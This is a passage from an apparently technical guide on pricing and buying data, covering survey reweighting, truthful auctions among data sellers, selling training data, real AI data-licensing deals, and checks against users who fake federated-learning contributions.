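Roth and Schoenebeck (2012), in *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply*, assume that the server knows how costs are distributed but not how they relate to the answers. Each user reports a cost, and the server buys the user's answer with a probability that falls as the reported cost rises. To correct for the bias this can cause, the server divides each answer it buys by the probability of buying it.

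Suppose the server buys from every type 1 user, 58% of type 2 users and 35% of type 3 users. On average it gets:

| | Answers bought | Users who say yes | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Type 2 | 58 | 29 | 1.73 | 50 |
| Type 3 | 35 | 3.5 | 2.83 | 10 |

The weighted total is 150. Dividing by the 300 people approached gives the correct 50%, while the unweighted answers would give 63%. In general, if $z_i$ is user $i$'s data and $A_i$ is the probability of buying it, the estimate is

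$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{bought}} \frac{z_i}{A_i}$$

Each user contributes $z_i/A_i$ with probability $A_i$ and zero otherwise, so the expected contribution is $z_i$ regardless of how costs and data are related. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and it works only if every user has some chance of selling.

The estimate also stays correct on average if the server's assumptions about how common each type is are wrong, because the probabilities it used are still known. Such a mistake only wastes money or makes the estimate less precise. Underestimating the highest cost is worse, because users with that cost then refuse every offer and the estimate is biased again.

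### The inverse-square-root rule

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. An answer of 1 that the server buys with probability $A$ counts as $1/A$ when it arrives and 0 when it doesn't, so its average square is $A \times (1/A)^2 = 1/A$. If $\pi_j$ is the share of users of type $j$, the variance of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{\pi_j}{A_j}$$

The expected payment per user is $\sum_j \pi_j v_j A_j$, where $v_j$ is the virtual cost (the user's own cost plus the rents that buying from that type hands to cheaper types). As with data sizes, each type has a noise term that falls as $1/A_j$ and a payment that rises with $v_j A_j$, so the square-root rule applies again. The fixed budget only sets the scale:

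$$A_j \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{v_j}}$$

The three types are equally common, so their virtual costs are 1, 3 and 8, as in the running example. This gives probabilities of 1, 0.58 and 0.35 and the weights in the table. The expected payment is 1.85 cents per user, or 556 cents in total.

In the exercise survey, the more complicated scheme has a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random offers of 4 cents. This gain is modest, but it is much larger when a few people have very high costs, because a flat price has to cover the highest cost.

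Halving the budget halves every probability, to 50%, 29% and 18%. The server already buys from every type 1 user at the original budget, so any extra money goes to the other types.

Approaching people may also cost money, which favours approaching fewer people and buying from a larger share of them. Suppose each approach costs 1 cent. The 556 cents would then cover 195 people at the probabilities above. The variance limit is 9% lower if the server instead approaches 136 people and buys from all of types 1 and 2 and from 66% of type 3.

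### The best rule treats cheap users alike

Roth and Schoenebeck minimise an upper bound on the variance instead of the variance itself. The two differ by at most $1/n$, which they consider a very good approximation. But the variance is itself a small multiple of $1/n$ unless the server buys from very few people, so the gap can be large relative to the variance. With the probabilities above, the bound is $1.85/n$ and the worst-case variance is $1.08/n$.

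*Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact solution. The server buys with the same probability from every user whose virtual cost is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the probability falls with the square root of the virtual cost, as before. The next table applies these formulas to the three types, and its last column shows how much higher the worst-case variance is under the simple rule.

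| Budget per user | Simple rule | Exact solution | Extra variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 cents | 50%, 29%, 18% | 50%, 29%, 18% | None |
| 1.85 cents | 100%, 58%, 35% | 64%, 62%, 38% | 10% |
| 3 cents | 100%, 100%, 63% | 86%, 86%, 70% | 5% |

The worst case for the limit is that everyone answers yes, but the true variance is highest when some of the cheap users answer no, because the answers then differ more. In the middle row, the worst case is that about a third of type 1 users and all users of the other types say yes. An answer of no counts as zero whatever its weight, so reweighting type 1's answers adds less noise, and the server can spend more on the other types.

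When the budget is small, the two rules give the same result. With a larger budget, the simple rule is still nearly as good, unless the survey has to work even under the worst possible relationship between people's costs and their answers.

### Post the probabilities as a menu

The server doesn't have to ask for costs. It can publish options that pair a chance of selling with a price, and let users choose. Chen and colleagues show that the earlier payment formula, with probabilities in place of data sizes, gives the lowest workable expected payments. Dividing each by the chance of selling gives the price. For the simple rule, the menu is:

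| Chance of selling | Price if sold | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.28 cents | 2.28 cents |
| 58% | 3.22 cents | 1.86 cents |
| 35% | 4.00 cents | 1.41 cents |

Users with low costs prefer the certain sale. Type 3 users choose the smallest chance of a sale because it is the only option whose price covers their cost.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an analyst who brings a scale to a public place to estimate the average weight of a population. Being weighed costs half the people $0, a quarter $4 and a quarter $8, and the budget is $7 per person. The best menu has two options, a certain sale for $7.20 or an 80% chance of a sale for $8. People with costs of $0 and $4 take the certain sale. People with a cost of $8 take the 80% chance, and the analyst multiplies their measured weights by 1.25.

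To choose well from such a menu, a user must weigh the chance of a sale against the price, which many people find hard. Roth and Schoenebeck prove that a simpler procedure gives the same result. The user reports a cost, and the server draws a price at random and buys if the price is at least that cost. In the running example, the price is 1 cent about 42% of the time, 2 cents 22% of the time and 4 cents 35% of the time. A type 2 user then sells in 58% of cases, as before, and each type's expected payment is the same as under the menu.

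Users have no reason to lie about their costs, because the reported cost doesn't affect the price. Overstating it can only lose them a profitable sale, and understating it can only make them sell at a loss. The server still needs the reported cost, because it can't tell from a sale at 4 cents whether to use a weight of 1 or 2.83.

### From averages to models

Chen and colleagues extend the method to linear regression, which predicts an outcome from features, such as the severity of a disease from age. They assume that the features are public and unrelated to cost, but the part of the outcome they don't explain may be related to cost in any way. If this unexplained part can be equally large in the positive and negative directions, the simple inverse-square-root rule is exactly right. Otherwise, the group of users the server treats alike may lie in the middle of the cost range instead of at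 the bottom.

*Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applies random prices and reweighting to a wider range of models. Users arrive one at a time, and the server posts a price for every possible data point based on what the model has learned so far. It therefore pays more for an example that would change the model a lot than for one the model already handles well.

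Such prices seem to require the server to see the data before buying. Abernethy and colleagues suggest that a trusted go-between, such as a hospital that has the patient's record, pass on the data only if the price covers the patient's cost.

They prove that with a budget of $B$, the model's expected loss exceeds the best possible by an amount of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{B}}$$

so four times the money halves the excess. The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how expensive the useful data are. It can be close to zero even when the average cost is high, if the examples the model needs happen to be cheap. The server doesn't need to know the distribution of costs, only a rough estimate of $\gamma$ or of the average cost.

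### Learn the costs from earlier arrivals

Chen and Zheng also drop the assumption that the server knows the distribution of costs, this time for estimating an average. Users arrive in random order and report their costs. For each new arrival, the server does the following:

1. It lists the costs that earlier users reported and adds the highest cost anyone could have.
2. It calculates the inverse-square-root rule as if this list were the whole population, merging types where the virtual costs come out in the wrong order.
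3. It applies the resulting probabilities and prices to the new user, and adds that user's reported cost to the list.

A user's reported cost affects only the offers to later users, so nobody gains by lying. The server could try to save money by collecting many users' reported costs before it buys anything, but those early users would have no reason to report honestly.

The server spends more on early users. Chen and Zheng show that the loss of precision from the $i$-th user is at most proportional to $1/(i\,b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the budget for that user. The sum of these bounds is smallest when $b_i$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{i}$. With 10,000 users and an average budget of 2 cents, their formula gives budgets of 5 cents for the 100th user, 1 cent for the 2,500th and half a cent for the last.

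The scheme's worst-case variance is provably at most about 16 times that of the best scheme that knows all the costs, plus small terms. The paper's summary describes this as a constant factor, which makes the loss sound smaller. When the budget is small, variance is inversely proportional to the money spent, so a factor of 16 is like losing fifteen-sixteenths of the budget. The true loss may be much smaller, and the paper leaves open whether a better guarantee is possible.

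The server should also invite people in random order. If the keenest people answer first, which seems likely in an open call for volunteers, the server will underestimate contributors' costs and set its early prices too low.

### When to accept some bias

An unbiased estimate needs some chance of buying data from everyone, including the most reluctant. Suppose 99 people in 100 have a cost of 1 cent and one has a cost of 100 cents. The expensive type has a virtual cost of 9,901 cents, because the other 99 people would also accept any offer high enough for that one. With a budget of 1 cent per person, the inverse-square-root rule buys from about half of the cheap users and one in 200 of the expensive ones, whose answers get a weight of almost 200. The variance is at most $3.94/n$, compared with a limit of $100/n$ for random offers of 100 cents.

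The server could ignore the expensive type. The limit then falls to $0.99/n$, and if answers lie between 0 and 1, the bias is at most 0.01. This gives a lower squared error for any survey of fewer than about 29,500 people. In larger surveys, random noise is so small that the bias matters more.

Chen and Zheng prove that to get the shortest confidence interval, the server should ignore everyone above a certain virtual cost, apply the inverse-square-root rule to the rest, and widen the interval by the share of people it ignored. They also have a version that learns the costs along the way, but it only guarantees an interval at most about 25 times as long as the best.

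In *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (Liao, Su and colleagues, 2021), the bias arises because some people refuse to take part. The paper considers a platform, such as a health app, where each person's data also reveal something about others with the same disease. Someone who stays away therefore still loses some privacy, and someone who joins loses more even without selling any data. People join if their cost is below a threshold, and the server minimises a weighted sum of variance and bias.

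For a given rate of participation, the best probabilities have the same shape as before, flat for cheap users and then falling with the square root of the virtual cost. If a user bears a fraction $b$ of the cost just by being on the platform, the virtual cost is

$$(1-b)\left(c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}\right)$$

where $F(c)$ is the share of users with a cost up to $c$ and $f(c)$ is the density of users at that cost. When $b$ is one half, every virtual cost halves, and the server can buy data for less than they cost the user to give. Low prices on such a platform are therefore poor evidence that people don't value privacy, since they partly reflect privacy that people have already lost.

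The same problem appears in systems that let users choose a level of privacy protection instead of a price. *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (2024) derives higher limits on the error when privacy demands and data are correlated. According to *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025), a server that weights users only by their privacy demands needs low covariance between those demands and the data to keep bias low.

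A server that wants to protect users' privacy may also prefer to weaken the weights. *Differentially Private Finite Population Estimation via Survey Weight Regularization* (2024) shrinks all weights towards a common value and calculates the amount of shrinkage that minimises the error for a given level of privacy. In the exercise survey, shrinking the weights halfway would move the estimate from 50% to about 57%. The method was designed for surveys such as a US study of family incomes that deliberately oversamples poor households. In that study, the best amount of shrinkage differed between questions.

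### What happens with real people

These guarantees assume that each user has a fixed cost and responds to prices rationally. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, ran a large experiment in which people stated how much they wanted for their Facebook data. They asked for 22% less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in, and 37% less when the suggested prices ran from $0 to $50 than when they ran from $50 to $100.

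A posted menu also suggests prices to people, so it may change the costs it is meant to reveal. This does no harm if the server uses the same wording and price range to estimate costs and to buy data. If it estimates costs with a low range and then buys with a high one, the most reluctant people may refuse, and reweighting can't correct for people who never sell.

The exact solution by Chen and colleagues requires virtual costs to rise with cost, and privacy costs can violate this condition. *What Is Privacy Worth* reports that people's valuations of privacy have a U-shaped distribution, with clusters at the extremes and few people in between. As with data sizes, a rare middle type can have a higher virtual cost than a type whose actual cost is higher. The version by Chen and Zheng allows for this, so it is the safer choice for privacy costs.

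Reporting a cost can also reveal the data. If people with a disease ask for more money, a high reported cost suggests that the person is ill, even if they sell nothing. *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023) describes a design that avoids this by making people equally likely to accept an offer, whatever their data are. This requires the server to know how costs are distributed among people with each answer, which is more than it needs for reweighting. Chen and Zheng leave the problem open for their scheme, in which users who care about privacy may not want to report a cost.

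## Buy from competing sellers in a data market

A survey buyer deals with thousands of people, so it can plan using the distribution of their costs. A company that needs labelled medical scans may find only three sellers, which is too few for such a distribution to mean much, and virtual costs depend on it. The sellers' data also differ in quality, so the lowest price per example isn't necessarily the best deal. But because the sellers compete, each one's offer limits what the others can charge. The server, which is the buyer here, can use this competition instead of knowledge about costs.

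### Rank sellers by the price of information

Hu and colleagues turn their square-root rule into an auction. They start with the case where the buyer knows how noisy each seller's data are, perhaps from a public test, but not what a sample costs the seller. The auction has five steps:

1. Each seller bids a price per sample.
2. The buyer multiplies each price by the seller's noise, the variance of a single sample. The result is the seller's score.
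3. The seller with the lowest score wins.
4. The buyer pays the price at which the winner's score would equal the runner-up's.
5. The buyer purchases the number of samples that is best at that price.

If $V$ is the winner's noise, $s_2$ the runner-up's score and $\beta$ the buyer's weight on accuracy, the price and the number of samples are

$$\bar p = \frac{s_2}{V}, \qquad n = V\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{s_2}}$$

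Suppose three sellers bid their true costs, and the weight on accuracy is 1,000,000:

| Seller | Cost per sample | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |

B wins, although its samples are the most expensive. The runner-up's score is 4, so the buyer pays B 4 per sample and takes 500 samples. The remaining noise costs the buyer 2,000 and the payment is 2,000, for a total of 4,000. A buyer who knew B's cost would pay 2 per sample and take 707 samples, for a total of 2,828. B keeps 1,000 of the 1,172 difference as profit, and the other 172 comes from buying fewer samples than would be worthwhile at B's true cost.

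The buyer's total is $\sqrt{s_2/s_1}$ times what it would be with known costs, where $s_1$ is the winner's score, so the excess here is 41%. If A's cost were 0.55 instead of 1, its score would be 2.2 and the excess would be only 5%. If the loss falls more slowly, with an exponent of 1/2 instead of 1, the original excess drops to 26%, because the buyer's total then depends less on the price of information.

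With a single bidder there is no runner-up, so Hu and colleagues use a fixed upper limit on scores instead. If that limit were 6 and B were the only bidder, the buyer's total would be 4,899.

### Why honest bids are best

B's bid decides whether B wins, but not the price or the quantity. B earns a profit of 1,000 with any bid below 4 and nothing with any bid above 4. A could beat B only by bidding less than 0.50. It would then have to sell 2,828 samples for 0.50 each that cost it 1 each, and would lose 1,414.

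The same holds for every seller. The rivals' bids set the price, as the random draw does in Roth and Schoenebeck's survey. A seller's own bid can't change it, so sellers don't need to guess what their rivals will do. If the buyer paid winners their own bids instead, B would want to bid just under 4, and if it guessed too high, the buyer would end up with A's less efficient data.

With so few sellers, collusion is a bigger worry than dishonest bidding. If A agreed to stay out, C's score of 6 would set the price, and B's profit would rise from 1,000 to 1,633. B could pay A 300 to stay out, and both would gain. The proof that honest bidding is each seller's best strategy covers only one seller deviating at a time, so it doesn't rule this out.

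### When only the seller knows the quality

Suppose that sellers report their own noise as well as a price. The winner's total revenue is $\sqrt{\beta s_2}$ whatever noise it reports, but a seller who claims cleaner data has to deliver fewer samples. If B claims a noise of 0.5 instead of 1, it supplies 250 samples at 8 each, still gets 2,000, and halves its costs. The buyer's total rises to 6,000. The buyer would do even worse if A claimed a noise of 1 instead of 4. A's score would then be 1, so it would beat B, and the buyer's total would be 7,071.

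To prevent this, Hu and colleagues have the buyer estimate the noise from the delivered samples. If the estimate is higher than the seller claimed, the buyer pays nothing, and the seller still bears the cost of the data. If the buyer could measure noise exactly, honesty would again be the seller's best strategy. A seller who understated its noise would not get paid, and one who overstated it would deliver more samples for the same money.

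In practice, an estimate from a limited sample is above the true value about half the time. Under such a strict test, an honest B would be paid 2,000 half the time but always spend 1,000, so it would break even on average. An honest winner expects a profit only if its chance of passing exceeds the ratio of its own score to the runner-up's, which is 2/4 here. If the two scores were closer, honest sellers would expect to lose money and would stay away.

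The buyer should therefore allow a margin of error. For 500 normally distributed samples, a test designed to fail honest sellers about 5% of the time accepts estimates up to about 12% above the claim. With this margin, B earns at least 900 on average by reporting honestly. If B claimed 0.9 instead, the number of samples would fall by a tenth, but B would pass only a little more than half the time, and its expected profit would fall to about a quarter of that amount.

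Hu and colleagues prove that, under this kind of test, if the buyer purchases enough data, each seller has a report close to the truth that is almost as profitable as any other, whatever its rivals report. This report states slightly more noise than the true amount, as a safety margin, and a price slightly above cost, to make up for the remaining chance of failing the test. Both adjustments shrink as the buyer purchases more data. In a standard case they are of order $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ for $N$ samples, so going from 500 samples to 50,000 reduces them to about an eighth. The buyer's extra cost from testing shrinks in the same way, but the extra cost from weak competition, 41% in the example, remains however much data the buyer purchases.

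This guarantee is weaker than the one for known quality, because a seller may still earn slightly more with a different report, and small purchases get little protection.

### What the simulations add

The main simulation uses CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs that many people have labelled. The buyer wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with a randomly chosen person. Ten simulated firms sell labels, and each supplies between two and ten independent labels per image. The buyer can count the labels but cannot directly tell how many are independent, because a firm might copy labels or use people who tend to give the same answers.

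Hu and colleagues calculated which claim would earn one firm the most if the others were honest. Without a test, the firm did best by exaggerating as much as possible. With a strict test, it did best by claiming far fewer independent labels than it supplied. With a lenient test, its best claim was only slightly too low, and as purchases grew, that claim approached the truth faster than under the strict test. More kinds of firm were also willing to take part under the lenient test.

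In a simpler simulation with normally distributed data, firms slightly exaggerated their quality under the lenient test and were too cautious under the strict one. A designer can therefore expect small errors in either direction. Both simulations fix the firm's price at its true cost, so they don't show what happens when a firm adjusts its price and its quality claim together.

The theory leaves open how to keep the buyer honest. In the main version, the buyer keeps the data even when the seller fails the test, and would therefore gain by failing honest sellers. Hu and colleagues note that the results still hold for large purchases if the buyer discards the failed data and buys elsewhere. This removes the incentive to cheat only if the seller can check that the buyer has deleted the data. Alternatively, an independent laboratory could run the test.

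The auction has only one winner, but Hu and colleagues say a buyer may want several sellers if they know about different parts of the problem, or if each has its own bias. If B's scans all came from one hospital, they could have very little noise and still mislead the buyer about other hospitals. They leave the problem of setting prices and quantities for several winners to later work.

### Buy labels one at a time

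Sometimes the buyer already has most of the information and lacks only some of the labels. For example, an estate agent may know the size and location of every house in a district but the sale price of only some of them. *How to Purchase Labels?* (Huang and Pinson, 2025) proposes a market where each seller holds one missing label. The buyer decides which label to buy next using active learning, a method that selects the examples expected to improve the model most.

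They compare two ways of choosing. The variance method picks the example $x$ with the highest value of

$$x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$$

where the rows of $X$ are the examples the buyer has already labelled. This value is high for houses unlike those the model has seen. The committee method trains several models on random resamples of the labelled data and buys the label on which their predictions disagree most. Both methods can be applied before the buyer sees the label.

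There are also two ways of paying. The buyer can pay each seller's asking price or pay in proportion to how much the label improved the model. Huang and Pinson tested both on house sales in Taiwan, with asking prices that they made up from each house's distance to the nearest metro station. Each method bought labels until the variance of the model's estimates had fallen by 20%:

| Method | Labels bought | Spent at asking prices | Spent when paying by improvement |
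|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 11 | £4.56 | £10.56 |
| Committee | 10 | £3.89 | £10.08 |
| Random choice | 20 | £10.08 | £9.98 |
| Cheapest first | 30 | £7.96 | £10.31 |

Buying the cheapest labels first took three times as many labels as the committee method and cost twice as much at asking prices. The last column is nearly constant because a buyer who pays a fixed rate for improvement pays about the same for a 20% gain, however many labels it takes. Under this rule, choosing labels well concentrates the payments on fewer sellers, who each earn more, but doesn't save the buyer money. Over 50 random splits of the data, the variance method's advantage over random choice was statistically significant, but the committee method's was not.

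A second test, on forecasting a building's energy use, gives active learning less support. Every label cost £30, so each method's £1,200 budget bought 40 labels. Random choice cut the forecast error by 12.7%, more than the variance method (11.1%) or the committee method (11.4%). Huang and Pinson conclude that active learning is more cost-efficient than random buying in both settings, but these final figures don't support that conclusion for energy.

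The payment rules also need work. Huang and Pinson call their market truthful in an "operational" sense, since a seller who asks for more is less likely to make a sale. But when the buyer pays asking prices, sellers can still gain by asking for more than they would accept. A seller who would accept £0.40 for a label worth £1 to the buyer gains by asking for £0.80, unless the higher price puts off the buyer. Paying by improvement removes this incentive because the asking price no longer affects the payment, but it gives the buyer a reason to understate what an improvement is worth. The buyer also sees each label before calculating the price and pays nothing if the label didn't help, so the seller bears that risk and has to trust the buyer's calculation.

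### Sell training data to someone who has their own

A firm that sells data has the opposite problem of not knowing how much each buyer would gain from the data. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024; latest version November 2026) studies a seller whose customers already have some data and can combine it with the seller's as they like.

Their example concerns classifiers that stop an AI system from giving harmful answers. Provider X's classifier wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe answers and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Provider Y's flags 16 and misses 44. If safe and harmful answers are equally common, both are right 70% of the time. Provider Z's classifier is less accurate. The seller can offer datasets that correct different shares of the two kinds of error, and would like to sell this menu:

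| Provider | Share of market | False alarms corrected | Missed harms corrected | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.5% | 20% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Y | 37.5% | 55% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Z | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0.35 |

A price of 0.10 equals the value of 10 more correct answers in every 100. The menu would bring in an average of 0.31 per provider. If X uses its classifier as before, it is slightly better off with its own option than with Y's (0.700 versus 0.695).

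But X could buy Y's dataset and set its own classifier to flag nothing. The classifier's accuracy would fall to 50%, but all its errors would be missed harms, and Y's dataset corrects every one of those. X would then be right every time and gain 0.74 after paying. Once the seller takes this into account, its best choice is to sell the complete dataset to everyone for 0.30.

A buyer can always make worse use of its own data and so pass for a buyer with worse data. A seller who tailors datasets to particular weaknesses therefore attracts buyers who create those weaknesses on purpose. Huang and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no classification, a single price for the complete dataset is best, provided buyers don't become rare too quickly as error rates rise. For example, buyers with both error rates twice as high must be at least an eighth as common. If all possible combinations of error rates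 are equally common, the best price is about 0.29, and two-thirds of buyers pay it. The result extends to more than two classes when buyers' data are differently corrupted versions of the same clean labels.

They assume that the seller can supply data that remove every error, at no cost, and that all buyers value a correct answer equally. Few real datasets come close to removing every error at no cost. Still, the advice for sellers is simpler than the advice for a server that buys from users with private costs, since such a server usually gains from offering a menu.

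A menu is more useful when buyers want to know different things. Li, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally*, consider a seller of live traffic data whose customers plan different routes. Their algorithm designs the menu from a random sample of traffic conditions, without a calculation for every possible state of every road. In a test on real traffic data, 40 samples were enough to design a menu that earned 95% of the highest possible revenue.

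They also work out when the seller can charge each buyer the full value of the data. Suppose the data are normally distributed, and each buyer wants to estimate a weighted combination of the variables. A buyer who cares only about rainfall has no use for a temperature forecast, so the seller can offer each forecast at its full value. If two buyers both want the rainfall forecast but one cares twice as much, the keener buyer will take the version priced for the other, so the seller has to leave that buyer some of the gain, much as a server pays low-cost users an information rent.

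### How companies actually buy training data

Most real purchases look nothing like these auctions. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected public deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that buyers and sellers mostly negotiate one to one, case by case. Their list includes:

| Data | Buyer | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp articles | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
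| Reddit posts | Google | About $60 million a year |
| HarperCollins non-fiction books | Microsoft | $5,000 a title, half to the author |
| Freepik stock images | Unnamed AI firms | 2 to 4 cents an image |
| Unpublished videos | OpenAI and Meta | $1 to $4 a minute |

The News Corp and Reddit deals are fixed-fee licences, and the other three have a price per unit. Companies also pay for labelling and for writing training examples. Annotation firms such as Scale AI sell labelled data and pay the people who label it. Mercor finds specialists to write training examples and typically charges the expert's hourly rate plus a fee.

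Prices are hard to compare because few are public. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) counts 73 announced deals, 57 of them with no disclosed amount. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only six of the 73 shared revenue with the people who created the data. Le Monde is an exception because it gives its journalists a quarter of the revenue from its AI deals, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union pressure.

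Publishers still sell flat licences, and Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported another multi-year agreement in November. But Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, told The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training is becoming a smaller part of them. Publishers increasingly sell the right to use their articles when an AI system answers a question, and some buyers pay according to use. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo is the first customer of a collective licence that pays publishers according to how much of their content the system uses and whether it credits them. An article that only helps to check a fact may earn less than one the answer displays. Google also has a scheme that ties payment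 to value, though some critics are sceptical of it, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026) in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*.

Paying by use avoids the hardest step in the theory, estimating how much a dataset will improve a model before training on it. This approach is hard to apply to training, because a finished model contains no record of how often it relied on each example.

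Auctions like the one by Hu and colleagues are rare because actual data markets differ from their setting in three ways. First, their sellers offer data about the same thing, so the buyer can rank the sellers by how noisy their data are, while a newspaper archive and a collection of forum posts have no common scale. Second, their sellers bear a cost for each sample, whereas another copy of an existing archive costs almost nothing. The archive owner's real cost is whatever it loses by letting one more company use the data, which is partly why exclusive licences cost more. Third, buyers can't inspect data freely before paying, because anyone who has seen the data can copy them.

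The auction fits commissioned labelling much better, because several firms can label the same photographs, each label costs them money, and the buyer can test the result. Other kinds of data may need quality standards before they can be auctioned. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point to grain, where buyers and sellers kept arguing about quality until official grades existed. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that publishers are trying to agree on common standards for AI licences. Jia and colleagues suggest that a marketplace train small models on samples from each dataset to predict how useful the whole dataset would be, so that buyers could compare sellers whose data differ.

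### Does any federated system offer a menu?

There appears to be no public record of a federated system that lets users choose from a menu of data sizes and payments. Many federated systems don't pay users at all. *FWeb3* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that FedML and Flower, two widely used software packages for federated learning, have no built-in way to pay rewards. The paper says that federated learning without incentives remains mostly limited to small groups that have agreed in advance to work together.

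The Cancer AI Alliance seems to fit that description. Healthcare Innovation's *CAIA Launches Scalable Federated Learning Platform to Accelerate Cancer Research* describes a platform on which cancer centres train shared models, with better research as the benefit. Eli Lilly offers access to models instead of money. According to IDA Ireland's *federated learning* page, Lilly's federated platform TuneLab lets biotech firms use drug-discovery models trained on years of the company's research data.

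FWeb3 scores each user's update by how much it improves the model, and a program on a blockchain pays out the rewards. Yan and colleagues found that in tests over a wide-area network, blockchain transactions added 21.3% to the running time and data transfers added 3.4%, so the payment system isn't prohibitively slow. But users learn what they have earned only after doing the work, whereas with a menu they know in advance.

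The closest thing to a menu comes from a small company, Ever Network. Its *Federated Learning* documentation describes programmes in which people train models on their own health data and earn credits for each round. Each programme has one set of terms, shown before anyone joins, so everyone who accepts gets the same terms whatever their costs. Insurers and employers can't take part as buyers. The company could test whether a menu would do better by adding a second option with more rounds and a lower rate per round, then comparing who chooses each.

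## Check that the delivered data are real and useful

The menu pays users for the number of examples they report, which they can fake. In the running example, a type 1 user accepts 228 cents for 100 examples, spends 100 cents on the work and gains 128 cents. If the same user trains on 50 examples and reports 100, the cost falls to 50 cents and the gain rises to 178 cents.

Fake data also stops the contract from sorting users by type. Type 3 users avoid the largest option because 100 real examples would cost them 400 cents. But inventing examples costs any user almost nothing, so a type 3 user who plans to cheat will choose the largest option too.

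### How users fake a contribution

The simplest way for users to cheat is to lie about how much data they have. They declare the size of their own datasets, and the server has no effective way to check, as *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out. If the server weights updates by the declared number of examples, overstating that number also gives a user more influence over the model. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) proposes estimating the amount of data from the update itself. When some users misreported their amounts, this improved the shared model by 3.17% on average over four common ways of averaging updates. But an estimate of quantity doesn't show whether the examples are genuine.

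Users can also pad their data with copies. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a user who duplicates a few examples until their dataset is as large as everyone else's. A measure based only on the amount of data can't detect this.

Other users, called free-riders, skip the training. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) covers users who never train and users who start honestly and stop later. The second group is harder to catch. A free-rider can work out how the shared model changed in the last round and send that change back as a new update. If several free-riders do this, their updates are identical, which helps the server spot them.

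People who label data can click at random, and anyone with a generative model can invent text or images.

In federated learning, updates from honest users differ from one another, so a fake one doesn't stand out. The server can't check an update by repeating the user's training, because it doesn't have the raw data.

### How much checking the menu needs

Suppose the server checks users' work and withholds payment from anyone who fails. Cheating saves a user some cost $g$, but it raises the chance of failing from $f$, the rate at which the check wrongly fails honest users, to $q$. If $S$ is the sum a user loses by failing, honest work pays better when

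$$(q - f)\,S > g$$

For the type 1 user who fakes half the data, $g$ is 50 cents and $S$ is 228 cents. If the check catches 30% of such users and wrongly fails 1% of honest ones, cheating costs 66 cents on average and saves 50, so the user does the work. If it catches only 20%, cheating costs 43 cents, less than it saves, so it is worthwhile.

The next table shows how far $q$ must exceed $f$ to deter users from cheating on the option meant for them when the server's only penalty is to withhold payment.

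| Option | Payment | Cost of honest work | Gap to deter faking half | Gap to deter faking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, 100 examples | 228 | 100 | 22% | 44% |
| Type 2, 58 examples | 186 | 116 | 31% | 62% |
| Type 3, 35 examples | 140 | 140 | 50% | 100% |

Type 1 users are the easiest to deter because they have information rent to lose. Type 3 users just break even, so only a perfect check stops them from faking everything. Blacklisting, which Kang and colleagues proposed, has the same weakness, since a blacklisted type 1 user loses 128 cents on every future job and a type 3 user loses nothing.

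The server could ask for a refundable deposit. The most profitable way for a type 3 user to cheat is to take the largest option and invent all 100 examples. If the check catches 60% of such users, a cheating user keeps the 228 cents 40% of the time, an average gain of 91 cents. A deposit of 152 cents cancels this gain, because the user loses the deposit 60% of the time, an average loss of 91 cents.

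Phone owners and crowd workers may well refuse to pay a deposit for a small job. If the server can't fine users, it can get the same deterrence by raising every payment by 152 cents, so that honest type 3 users also have something to lose. For one user of each type, this adds 456 cents to a bill of 554 cents. A deposit costs the server much less, but if the check wrongly fails 1% of honest users, a type 1 user expects to lose about 4 cents in payment and deposit, which the server has to add to the payment.

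### Repeat a random sample of the work

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repeat a user's training without seeing the data. Users publish a digital fingerprint of their data and of each update, so they can't change either later. The system then picks some updates at random, and a committee of computers repeats the training behind them. The computers use secure multi-party computation, in which each holds a scrambled share of the data and none can read the data.

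The recomputed update never matches the original exactly, because the two calculations round differently. Su and colleagues therefore measure the usual differences over 100 honest training steps and reject any update whose difference falls outside that range. They tested this on an image classifier and two language models, the larger with 600 million parameters. No attack both passed the check and had its intended effect, including attacks that reused old updates, and the check rejected no honest update.

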